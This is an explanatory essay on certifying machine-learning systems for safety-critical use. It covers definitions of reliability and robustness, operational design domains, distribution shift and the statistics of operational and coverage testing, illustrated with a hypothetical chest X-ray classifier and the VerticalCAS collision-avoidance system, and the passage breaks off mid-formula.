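# Reliability and robustness as certification objectives for learned systems

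## What is being certified, and for which conditions?

In safety certification, an authority or an independent assessor examines evidence about a product and decides whether the product is acceptable for a stated use. Aircraft equipment, railway signalling and medical devices all go through some form of certification before the public depends on them. For a medical device, the decision is whether to allow it on the market. Definitions vary in strictness. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) requires written assurance from a third party that the product conforms to specified requirements. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other transport firms, uses the word more broadly and does not require an outside authority.

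Some of these products now contain a learned system, meaning one whose behaviour developers fit to data by machine learning instead of writing it as rules. Assessors want such a system to be reliable and robust. A reliable system consistently behaves as intended under stated conditions, and engineers usually express reliability as a probability of failure. A robust system can maintain a level of performance when inputs or conditions change. Both terms have competing definitions, but these are enough to start with.

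### What a certificate asserts

An assessor who signs a certificate claims that a specific system, used for a specific purpose in specific conditions, carries no more than a specified level of risk. Changing any of these four parts makes it a different claim. For instance, a manufacturer who retrains a learned system on new data has changed the system, even if the product keeps its name and screen layout.

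The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Risk is never zero, so a system counts as safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that context. That level differs, for example, between commercial and military service for the same aircraft. For commercial jets it has become very low. The fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew once a day would, on average, fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

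The conditions a certificate covers matter as much as its risk figure. Manufacturers in many industries present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards will keep outcomes safe in the anticipated environments. The National Academies point out that this argument holds only if the system runs in environments similar to those its designers considered. The certificate can therefore still be correct if the system fails under other conditions, and it does not cover those conditions however well the system performs under the stated ones.

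As an invented example, suppose a manufacturer seeks approval for a classifier that flags collapsed lung (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays. The manufacturer claims that the classifier gives a wrong answer on fewer than 2% of X-rays of adults who are standing or sitting upright, taken on scanners of three named makes. A real manufacturer would have to state the rates of missed cases and false alarms separately, because a useless product can have a low overall error rate. If one X-ray in a hundred shows a collapsed lung, a program that never flags anything is wrong only 1% of the time.

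### A specification made of examples

Certification of conventional software relies on traceability. Engineers write down what the system must do, break each requirement into finer ones, and link every fine requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. An auditor can then pick a requirement such as "close the valve above 80 degrees" and find the code that implements it. Delseny and colleagues find that traceability is central to ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. DO-178C, its counterpart for airborne software, also requires tests to exercise every condition that contributes to a decision in the program.

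An auditor finds no such lines in a learned system. Developers start with a training set of pairs (x, u), where x is an input and u is the right answer for it, and choose a family of functions h with adjustable parameters θ. An algorithm then tunes θ until the outputs of h come close to those of an unknown target function f. For the X-ray classifier, x is an image, u is a radiologist's verdict, f gives the true state of the lung, and θ may be millions of numbers. The requirement "flag a collapsed lung" does not correspond to any particular group of those numbers. The program around them mostly multiplies and adds, and it would look much the same if the task were recognising dogs, so a test that runs every branch of it reveals very little about how well the system reads X-rays.

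Delseny and colleagues separate three reasons why the trained function differs from the target function f. The chosen family may contain no function close to f (approximation error). The training set is only a sample, so the function that fits it best is not the best in the family (estimation error). And the tuning algorithm may stop before it reaches even that best fit (optimisation error). Estimation error poses a particular problem for a certifier because it comes from the specification itself. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two known cases should get an answer between theirs, but some learning algorithms do not behave that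 way.

A system can also fit its examples for the wrong reason. The National Academies mention a bear-versus-dog classifier that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A written requirement would have named the animal, but the pictures were consistent with classifying by either the animal or the snow.

One can still write a requirement for the whole component, such as "wrong on fewer than 2% of images", and test it. The National Academies expect verification of learned components to depend on testing, since methods for mathematically proving a program's properties do not yet scale to large networks and cover only narrow classes of input change. But the error rate depends on which images are tested, so two hospitals can test the same classifier honestly and get different results.

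### Training, test and operational distributions

A distribution assigns a probability to each kind of input. Three of them matter for a certificate:

- The training distribution is the one from which developers drew the examples they fitted the system to.
- The test distribution is the one from which somebody drew the examples used to measure its errors.
- The operational distribution describes what the system meets in use.

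Write e(x) = 1 if the system is wrong on input x and 0 if it is right. A test estimates

E_test = Σ P_test(x) · e(x),

whereas the claim in the certificate concerns

E_op = Σ P_op(x) · e(x).

Both lines use the same function e but different weights, so the test result carries over to operation to the extent that the weights agree on the inputs where the system fails. Developers often set aside part of the data collected for training as a test set. The test distribution then matches the training distribution, but both may differ from the operational one.

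Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. The National Academies trace it to three causes: training data that cover part of the intended conditions poorly, training data that come from a simulator, and a change in the mix of cases. A change in the mix matters because learning algorithms keep the overall error low by allowing more mistakes on rare cases, so the error rate rises where those cases are common. According to the National Academies, this happens frequently when a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital is used at a hospital that treats, for example, military veterans or people from rural areas.

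Suppose the hypothetical classifier is wrong on 1% of ordinary images and on 10% of images from patients with advanced emphysema, a lung disease that can look like a collapsed lung on an X-ray. At the hospital that supplied the test data, 5% of patients have advanced emphysema, so the error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. At a specialist chest clinic, 30% do, so the error rate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 10% = 3.7%. The clinic's error rate is almost twice the claimed rate, even though the classifier and the kinds of image are the same.

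### Operational design domain and intended use

If a system's performance depends on conditions, somebody has to write those conditions down. The usual term for them, "operational design domain" (ODD), comes from automated driving. The first edition of standard J3016, issued by the engineering association SAE International in January 2014, used the term "driving modes" for situations such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The next edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), preferred ODD for many of those uses. SAE International's 2021 edition advises against the older term on the grounds that it is imprecise and leaves out many of the conditions that characterise an ODD.

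The operational design domain (ODD) is the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to function. It can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and it can require the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One example in J3016 is a driverless vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

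An ODD states the conditions in which a vehicle is intended to operate. Writing "daylight only" is no evidence that the vehicle drives well in daylight, and J3016 imposes no performance requirements of its own. Under University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles, a developer must show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control back to a driver. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions, the guidance suggests restricting them further. This gives manufacturers a legitimate option when they lack evidence, but it makes the product less useful.

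The boundary of an operational design domain (ODD) can be imprecise. J3016 describes a motorway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature may continue with the help of a digital map or the vehicle ahead, and under the standard this does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD. When the lines stay hidden for longer, the feature prompts the human to take over.

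Other fields have borrowed the idea. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes ODDs for AI systems in general, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, describes a system that inspects photographs of welds for defects. Experts defined the system's ODD by setting limits on image brightness, rotation (−30° to +30°) and sideways displacement of the part (up to 5 millimetres). These limits are easier to check than most because they concern the geometry and brightness of the picture, which software can try to measure. A condition such as "adult" is harder to check because a program would normally have to take the patient's age from the record, and records contain mistakes.

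In medicine, the nearest counterpart of the ODD is the intended use, a statement of what a device is for and which patients it is used on. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) recommends that it specify a target population, a type of imaging, an organ system and a decision context such as screening or triage. According to a copy of the record at Innolitics, dental software cleared in the US in September 2023 is intended to help dentists find dark areas around the root tips of permanent (not milk) teeth on one type of dental X-ray. It does not replace the dentist's own review.

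Intended use includes the decision that follows from the output, which a list of physical conditions can miss. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* raises the question of whether a model validated for its sensitivity in screening, where few people are ill, would avoid false alarms well enough in a triage queue, where many are. The scanners and anatomy could be identical in both settings. This is why *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) ties the choice of validation method to the specific intended use as well as to the technology.

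### Inputs unlike the data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is improbable or impossible under some reference distribution, normally that of the training data. The reference distribution has to be specified because the same input can be OOD relative to one distribution and ordinary under another. Suppose all the training images for the X-ray classifier came from two of the three approved makes, and the manufacturer collected images from the third make only for testing. At a hospital that owns only the third make, every image is OOD relative to the training distribution, even though it is routine and within the approved conditions.

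The reverse can also happen. If the training archive contained children's X-rays that nobody filtered out, a child's image would be ordinary relative to the training data but outside the intended use. The manufacturer's written statement of intended use sets one boundary, and the collected data sets another, often without anyone having chosen it. Four inputs from the invented example show how the two boundaries intersect.

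| Input | Written conditions | Training data (assumed) | Frequency in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray from a portable bedside machine | Outside if the patient lies flat; unclear if the patient sits up and the machine is of an approved make | None | Daily in intensive care |
| X-ray of a child | Outside | Some, unfiltered | Occasional, through misrouting |
| Image after a scanner software update | Inside: the make has not changed | None | Every image from the day of the update |
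| Adult with a rare implant | Inside | None | A few a year |

The portable machine exposes a gap in the claim's wording, which the manufacturer can fix. The software update is harder to deal with. It may alter the contrast or sharpening of every image, so if the classifier performs poorly on the changed images, the whole hospital is affected at once. The manufacturer may not even know that the implant exists. The National Academies describe many applications as open worlds, in which a system encounters novel objects or diseases even within its approved domain.

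The implant also barely changes the error rate. If one image in 10,000 shows it and the classifier is wrong on every such image, the overall rate rises by 0.01 of a percentage point. The claim of "below 2%" can stay true while the product fails every patient who has the implant. An assessor has to settle two questions, one of which is how reliability differs from robustness. The answer determines whether this product is reliable, robust, both or neither.

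The other question is whether testing across the approved domain can replace evidence about OOD inputs. A manufacturer might argue that it can, because the approval covers only that domain and a manufacturer that has tested all of it need not provide evidence about anything outside it. This argument has some force for an X-ray of a child, which is outside the approved domain, although a busy hospital may submit one anyway. It is weaker for the software update and the implant, which are both inside the domain, because a test programme includes them only if somebody anticipated them and could obtain the images.

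## How does reliability differ from robustness?

Most engineers would probably call the hypothetical X-ray classifier reliable but hesitate to call it robust, because it fails on the rare implant. The standards define both terms in several incompatible ways, so they do not settle whether the classifier is reliable or robust.

### The published definitions

The simplest definition of reliability, "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", comes from ISO/IEC 27000, a vocabulary for information security. Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical engineering, repeats it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definitions of both reliability and robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723. ISO/IEC (2025) has since circulated a draft standard, 24029-3,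 on measuring the robustness of neural networks. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, uses "robustness" in an older sense.

| Document | Term | What has to hold | Where it has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27000 | Reliability | Behaviour and results are consistent and as intended | Not stated |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Reliability | The item performs as required, without failure | Given conditions, for a given time |
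| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Robustness | The system maintains its level of performance | "A variety of circumstances" |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness | The system maintains its level of performance | "Any circumstances" |
| DO-178C | Robustness | The software continues to operate correctly | Abnormal inputs and conditions |

The word "intended" in the first row rules out a system that gives the same wrong answer every time. But a manufacturer could meet that wording without naming any conditions or period of use. The TS 5723 definition includes both, so an assessor can count failures against it. As NIST explains the TS 5723 terms, reliability means correct operation in expected use over the system's whole life. Robustness extends to uses that nobody anticipated, where the system should also keep potential harm to people low.

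The avionics sense of robustness differs in that rejecting an input can count as success. When a sensor sends an altitude that no aircraft could reach, no right answer can be computed from it, so correct software rejects the value. Definitions built on a "level of performance" handle such inputs badly. If a hospital sends the chest classifier an X-ray of a foot, there is no accuracy to maintain, and the only good response is a refusal. The ISO/IEC draft partly allows for this by accepting organisational ways of achieving robustness, such as handing control to an operator once the system detects a disturbance.

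### Part of reliability, or separate from it?

ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, lists robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also treats robustness as one part of reliability for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The other parts are consistency across repeated runs, predictability of failure, and safety, which here means how severe the failures are. All four are independent of raw capability, so an agent that does equally badly on every run could score well on consistency. Under TS 5723, that agent would not count as reliable because it does not perform as required.

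Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025), in *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*, instead treat the two as separate properties and attribute a model's failures to a lack of either reliability or robustness. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, identify reliability with accuracy on data from the training distribution, and discuss robustness as what one hopes for when that distribution changes. But they also use "reliability" as an umbrella term for the whole subject.

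The two arrangements can be reconciled because TS 5723 ties reliability to given conditions. Whether robustness is part of reliability then depends on which conditions the manufacturer states. If they include slightly blurred images, the system must cope with blur to perform as required, so robustness to blur is part of reliability. If they include only sharp images, a failure on a blurred image counts against robustness but not reliability. The ISO/IEC 25059 hierarchy fits the first case, and the division by Heim and colleagues seems to fit the second.

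### Both ideas as formulas

With e(x) marking the system's errors as before, the expected error under a distribution P is

E(P) = Σ P(x) · e(x),

and the reliability per case is 1 − E(P). This needs only one distribution, and it weights each input by how often it occurs.

Robustness needs at least two distributions. Let P stand for normal conditions, and let S be a set of altered distributions, such as the same patients with blurred images or the same patients on another scanner. Engineers can then compute either of two quantities:

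- Largest drop: the maximum of E(Q) − E(P) over all Q in S.
- Worst case: the maximum of E(Q) over all Q in S.

The drop measures how much performance the system loses, and the worst case measures how low its performance falls. Under one of the main methods in the ISO/IEC draft, a system counts as robust if its drop stays below a threshold that the assessors fixed in advance.

The draft also describes stability, which means that the output does not vary under specified perturbations. If h(x) is the output for input x and t is a perturbation, stability requires h(t(x)) = h(x) for every t in the specified set. This condition does not depend on the correct answer.

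Reliability weights each scenario by its likelihood, while worst-case robustness treats all scenarios in the chosen range equally, so failure in a single unlikely scenario can make a system non-robust. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes the same difference between robustness and uncertainty estimates, which also weight scenarios by likelihood. If S includes the distribution of patients with the implant, the classifier's worst-case error is 100%, but its expected error barely changes because so few patients have the implant.

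The formulas also show how far the overall error rate E(P) limits the error rate in any one condition. If a condition makes up a share w of all cases and the system is wrong on a fraction c of those cases, those errors add w · c to the total, so c can be no larger than E(P)/w. With an overall error rate of 2%, a condition that covers 20% of cases can have an error rate of at most 10%. For the implant, w is 0.0001 and the limit is 20,000%, so the error rate could be anything up to 100%.

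### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who claims a system is robust has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system should withstand ("robustness to what"), because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. The paper criticises Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust, for leaving this open.

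The first choice is partly a choice of metric. In a filter that selects safe videos for children, Tamponi and colleagues would rather lose some acceptable videos than let a harmful one through. In a system that detects shoplifters, an operator may accept false alerts to catch most thieves. The metric also matters for the X-ray classifier. Suppose that among 1,000 sharp images, 10 of which show a collapsed lung, it misses 1 and raises 15 false alarms. On blurred versions of the same images, it misses 6 and raises 10 false alarms. It makes 16 errors both times, so its accuracy is robust to blur even though it misses 6 patients instead of 1.

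The second choice requires knowing where people will use the system. For computed tomography (CT) scans, Tamponi and colleagues mention differences in scanner model, patient size and radiation dose. They consider an instruction such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" too vague, since a model may work on several distributions within one application and fail completely on inputs from an unrelated application.

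Freiesleben and Grote break the claim down further, into four parts. The target T is whatever should stay stable. The modifier M is whatever may change. The domain D is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance α is the largest acceptable effect. The target is robust if, for every m in D,

d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α,

where d measures distance and do(M) = m means that somebody sets the modifier to m. Nobody has to make the change in reality, as long as the target would stay stable if they did. For the X-ray classifier, T could be the share of collapsed lungs it finds, M the make of scanner, D the three approved makes, and α two percentage points. One oddity is that a distance has no direction, so under this formula an improvement of three points breaks the tolerance just as a loss of three points does. A drop, as in the ISO/IEC draft, does not have this problem.

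Under this definition, the phrase "any circumstances" is also a problem. Freiesleben and Grote conclude from the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results in learning theory, that every model's performance will fall on some deployment distribution. A domain that contains everything is therefore of little use. Read literally, the ISO/IEC draft's wording sets a standard that no learned system can meet, although the draft also requires a documented domain and specific perturbations.

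### More robust and still worse

Suppose blur reduces model A's accuracy from 99% to 95% and model B's from 80% to 79%. Under the ISO/IEC draft, a smaller drop means a more robust system, so if the maximum allowed drop is two percentage points, B passes and A fails. Yet A is more accurate than B on any mixture of sharp and blurred images. Ranking the models by worst-case accuracy instead would put A first.

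A's larger drop still matters for its certificate. If a share s of the images is blurred, A's error rate is 1% + s · 4%, which exceeds a claimed limit of 2% once more than a quarter of the images are blurred. An assessor can use the drop to calculate how far conditions can change before the reliability claim fails, but only for a system that met the claim to begin with, which B did not. Similarly, Freiesleben and Grote call good performance on fresh data from the training distribution necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

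The program that never flags a collapsed lung gives the same output for a sharp image, a blurred image and a black square, so it passes every stability test. Blur does not lower its accuracy either, because its error rate always equals the share of patients who have a collapsed lung. If that share is 1% in the test data and 5% in an emergency department, the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, and a test that alters only the images would never reveal the increase.

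Real systems can show a milder form of the same behaviour. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. It used yes/no questions from three medical datasets, giving 21 combinations of model and dataset. For each question, it kept the text but removed the image, replaced it with a black one, or swapped in an unrelated medical image from the same dataset. The averages were as follows.

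| Image supplied | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76.2% | 87.1% | 100% |
| None | 54.4% | 79.0% | 60.4% |
| Black image | 54.0% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Unrelated image | 56.0% | 90.1% | 61.9% |

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to the answer it chose, so a pure guess would have a confidence of 50%. On average, the models were more confident with an unrelated image than with the right one, although their accuracy fell to 56%. The last column is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two unrelated sets of yes/no answers would match about half the time at the study's average yes rates. The agreement beyond coincidence is therefore roughly 7 to 11 percentage points.

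Wu and colleagues use the term "stable wrongness" for incorrect answers that a model gives confidently and repeatedly, even without the patient's image. These answers pass a common check, in which developers ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign that the answers are right. About 19% of the answers that one such method rated low-risk were wrong. The best of these methods scored 0.586 on average at telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

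Wu and colleagues propose a different score, based on how far a model's preference between yes and no moves when they remove or degrade the image. It reached 0.736, but they fitted it to labelled right and wrong answers from the same datasets, which probably helped. In 7 of the 21 combinations, the confidence interval for the improvement includes zero. Their breakdown of the score is more relevant to stability tests, because it shows that whether the yes/no answer stayed the same under these changes was almost useless for detecting errors (0.538).

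The study covers only yes/no questions and mostly small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a black or unrelated image can itself act as a cue. Still, the experiment shows why a stability requirement must specify exactly which perturbations it covers. A model's output should not change when an image is slightly blurred, because the right answer stays the same. But removing the image removes the evidence, so a model that still answers with the same confidence has a defect, even if its output is stable.

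### Inside and outside the intended domain

The ISO/IEC draft divides robustness by whether perturbations lie inside or outside the conditions for which a system is approved. In-domain robustness concerns special conditions that can occur within the intended domain, such as outliers and rare events. OOD robustness concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside it.

The draft illustrates this with a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany. A poor microphone, background speech or a technical term borrowed from English would test its in-domain robustness, while a speaker of Austrian German would test its OOD robustness. Good results with Austrian speakers would help users understand the consequences of using the product in Austria, though they would not make it a product designed for Austria.

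This rule easily classifies the implant, which lies inside the written conditions, and the child's X-ray, which lies outside them. The scanner software update is harder to classify because the draft extends OOD robustness to conditions where only the distribution of the data differs. In its example, the intended speakers are half men and half women, but the actual speakers are 80% men. Each recording is of an expected kind, and only the proportions of men and women differ.

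Under in-domain assessment, the draft introduces "distribution-shift robustness", the ability to generalise to data from a distribution statistically different from that of the training data, including after real-world changes in the deployment environment. If the developers trained the recogniser on equal numbers of men and women, the group with 80% men differs from the training data in this way, so it belongs under both headings.

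The difficulty arises partly because the two passages use different reference distributions. The OOD passage compares the data with the intended domain, while the distribution-shift passage compares them with the training data. After the software update, the X-rays are within the written conditions but unlike anything in the training set. Considered separately, each image is in-domain by the first comparison, but the images are a distribution shift by the second.

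Under the draft, an organisation must document whether it is assessing in-domain or OOD robustness, and the choice affects what it has to cover. For in-domain robustness, it must cover as much of the intended domain as possible and check each part against a threshold. For OOD robustness, it chooses which alternative domains or unusual circumstances to consider. On this wording, a manufacturer could classify the software update as OOD and then choose to study something else, although a separate clause requires it to identify risks to robustness. ISO/IEC circulated the text for comment in December 2025, so a final version may remove the ambiguity.

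### Is the dispute only about words?

One objection is that these disagreements disappear once engineers write down what they mean. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that NIST's definitions don't specify what it means to "perform as required" or which circumstances are relevant. Engineers have to turn such language into specific technical requirements. If a manufacturer publishes a product's expected error, the list of perturbations, the drop in performance under each one and the tolerances, an assessor can judge the product without deciding which results count as reliability and which as robustness.

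This is a fair point about finished test results, but the manufacturer and the assessor use the definitions earlier, when they decide which tests to run. Suppose a rule requires only that the X-ray classifier be "reliable". Under TS 5723, the manufacturer must report a failure rate under the given conditions, which it can estimate from a random sample of X-rays of upright adults. A sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no implant. Under ISO/IEC 25059, reliability includes robustness, so the manufacturer must also report results under perturbed or unusual conditions. If the implant is on the list of conditions, someone has to find patients who have one.

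Other definitions require different tests. A manufacturer that has to show stability can compare outputs before and after each perturbation without paying radiologists to label the images, but a program that never flags anything would pass. A manufacturer that has to show performance under "any circumstances" could test children, feet and animals and still have more circumstances left to test.

The purpose of a measurement can determine whether a manufacturer must set a pass threshold. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes robustness assessment from detailed performance analysis, although it says both may compare results with and without a given feature. Suppose the manufacturer measures the classifier's error rate on patients with emphysema. If it does so to understand the product better, it doesn't need a threshold. If it is assessing robustness to emphysema by how much performance drops, it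 must set a threshold beforehand, and the classifier fails if the drop exceeds it.

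## How is reliability inside an operational design domain shown?

Suppose the X-ray classifier's manufacturer has to report reliability in the TS 5723 sense, as a failure rate under stated conditions. It can't check every X-ray that hospitals will take, so it tests a sample and calculates how high the true failure rate could still be. Testing on a sample of inputs as they occur in use is called operational testing. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues described it as established practice for conventional software but "still in its infancy" for learned components. They knew of only two studies that explicitly tested such components against their expected use.

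### Drawing the sample

An operational test starts from the operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in actual use. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines it as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". In a telephone service described in Musa (1999), 18% of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered voice calls without a pager, and 15% are fax calls. A profile for the X-ray classifier would give the share of patients in each age group, the share of images from each scanner make, and the frequency of conditions such as emphysema.

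The tester then draws cases with those probabilities. In a hospital, the easiest way is to take consecutive X-rays and exclude only those outside the intended use. Patients with emphysema then appear about as often as they will in practice, even if nobody has measured how often.

Many existing datasets do not reflect how often each category occurs in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers normally collect balanced training data because they want the model to perform well on every category. A test set held back from that data is also balanced, so the model's error rate on it can be far from its error rate in use.

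Next, someone has to decide whether each output was right. For the classifier, two radiologists could read each X-ray, with a CT scan where they disagree. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this step often makes a test take much longer than the program's normal running time. An image classifier may need only a second per X-ray, so nearly all the time spent testing it goes into obtaining the right answers.

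### From a count of errors to a bound

Let p be the probability that the classifier is wrong on a random X-ray from actual use. If the images are independent, it gets through n of them without an error with probability (1 − p)^n. The manufacturer wants n to be large enough that a classifier with an unacceptable p would rarely do so by luck. If α is the largest chance of such luck that the assessor will accept, then

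(1 − p)^n ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and for small p the answer is close to 3/p.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free cases needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |
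| One in a billion | About 3 billion |

The 95% means that a classifier with a failure rate of 2% or more would pass the 149-image test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below 2%, which would also depend on what the assessor believed before the test.

Few classifiers get through a long test without errors. When errors occur, the upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer would be only 5%. For 12 errors in 1,000 images, the observed rate is 1.2% and the bound is about 1.9%, so the manufacturer can claim a rate below 2%. With 13 errors, the bound would be slightly above 2% and the claim would fail.

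Good classifiers also often fail small tests. The classifier from the earlier example, with a true error rate of 1.45% at the hospital that supplied the data, meets the claim but has only an 11% chance of classifying 149 images without an error and a 31% chance of making 12 errors or fewer in 1,000. With 10,000 images and the same 95% confidence, it would pass more than 99% of the time. A manufacturer with a good product therefore has a reason to pay for more images than the minimum. It should not repeat a small test on fresh images until the classifier passes, because a classifier with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

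Testing a claim about missed cases takes more scans, because only patients with a collapsed lung can provide evidence about them. To show a miss rate below 1% with no misses, the manufacturer needs 299 such patients. If 1% of patients have a collapsed lung, finding that many would take about 29,900 consecutive scans. Picking 299 positive cases from an archive would be much cheaper. But those cases would have to resemble the ones that arrive in practice, and an archive built for teaching could easily contain too many obvious ones.

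### What can make the bound wrong

The bound's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the reference answers. Suppose the classifier's true error rate is 1.45% and the radiologists' answers are wrong on 1% of images, independently of the classifier's mistakes. The measured error rate is then about 2.4%, so a classifier that meets the claim appears to fail it. It is more dangerous for the test to understate the error rate. This can happen if the classifier learned from the same radiologists' readings and picked up one of their habitual mistakes, because the shared mistakes count as correct answers.

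Independence often fails too. Images from one hospital share scanners, staff and a local population, so errors tend to come in groups. A common correction replaces the number of images n with an effective number,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of images from each hospital and ρ is the correlation between errors on two images from the same hospital. Take 1,000 images from ten hospitals, 100 from each, and a ρ of just 0.05. The effective number is 168. The observed error rate of 1.2% is then worth about 2 errors in 168 images, and the upper bound rises from 1.9% to about 3.7%.

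Some failures, such as those caused by an unusual scanner setting, affect a whole hospital. Testing more images from the same hospitals adds no evidence about how common these failures are, so n in the zero-failure rule becomes the number of hospitals. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one hospital in ten has such a setting, the manufacturer must test 29 hospitals, chosen at random from those that will use the product, and find the problem in none of them.

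The model also has to stay fixed, since a retrained classifier is a different system. If developers retrain it after seeing its errors, they can't fairly test the new version on the same images, because those images informed the retraining. The bound applies to the operational profile that produced the sample, so a clinic with a different mix of patients can have a different error rate.

### Testing every listed condition

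Most images in operational testing show common cases. A consecutive series would need about 1.5 million X-rays to include 149 patients with the rare implant. Coverage testing avoids the need for such a large sample by deliberately including every listed condition, or every combination of conditions, however rare. The National Academies list testing for coverage and testing to estimate error rates as separate tasks.

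The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. If the manufacturer describes X-rays by six attributes, such as age group, body size and exposure, with four values each, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Applying the 149-image test to each would take about 610,000 images. Even then, if the classifier had a 2% error rate in every combination, about 200 combinations would pass by luck. To keep the chance of even one such pass below 5%, the manufacturer would need 560 images per combination, or about 2.3 million in total.

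Pairwise coverage is an alternative that needs fewer images. It requires every pair of values from two different attributes to appear together in at least one test. The six attributes have 240 such pairs, and each image contains 15 of them, so the tester needs at least 16 combinations of values. About 20 well-chosen combinations are enough. With 149 images of each, the total is roughly 3,000 images.

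Pairwise testing needs fewer combinations, but it can miss failures that depend on three or more attributes. 20 combinations can include at most 400 of the 1,280 possible triples of values. If the classifier fails only on elderly, heavily built patients with low-exposure X-rays, a pairwise test may never include such a patient. Pairwise coverage is therefore reasonable if the tester has grounds to think that failures usually depend on one or two attributes. This is hard to establish in advance for a learned system, because nobody wrote down its internal rules.

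*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) aims to cover all the relevant combinations of conditions for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into ranges produced 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

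The researchers cut this to 192,000 by considering only intruding aircraft in level flight and ignoring the previous advice. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can change altitude by at most about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, they therefore kept only encounters in which the difference in altitude was at most 100 + 53τ feet, where 100 feet is the threshold for a near collision. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations.

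The existing simulations supplied 1.97 million rows of data, which fell into only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%. The low figure is not surprising, since the simulations weren't designed for coverage, but it shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered if it contains at least one row of data, even if the system gave the wrong advice, and they call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Applying the zero-failure rule for a 2% failure rate to every combination would take about 11.4 million independent encounters. The first reduction also deserves more scrutiny than the physical limits, because VerticalCAS takes the previous advice as an input, and a test with one value of it provides little evidence about the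 other eight.

Covering the domain also does not ensure that the data occur in realistic proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks in its guidance for both pairwise coverage of the parameters and data sampled from a prescribed distribution. They divided the altitude difference into 100 ranges and found data in about 90% of them. But most encounters lay within 500 feet, whereas the target distribution spread over 2,800 feet in each direction.

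They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

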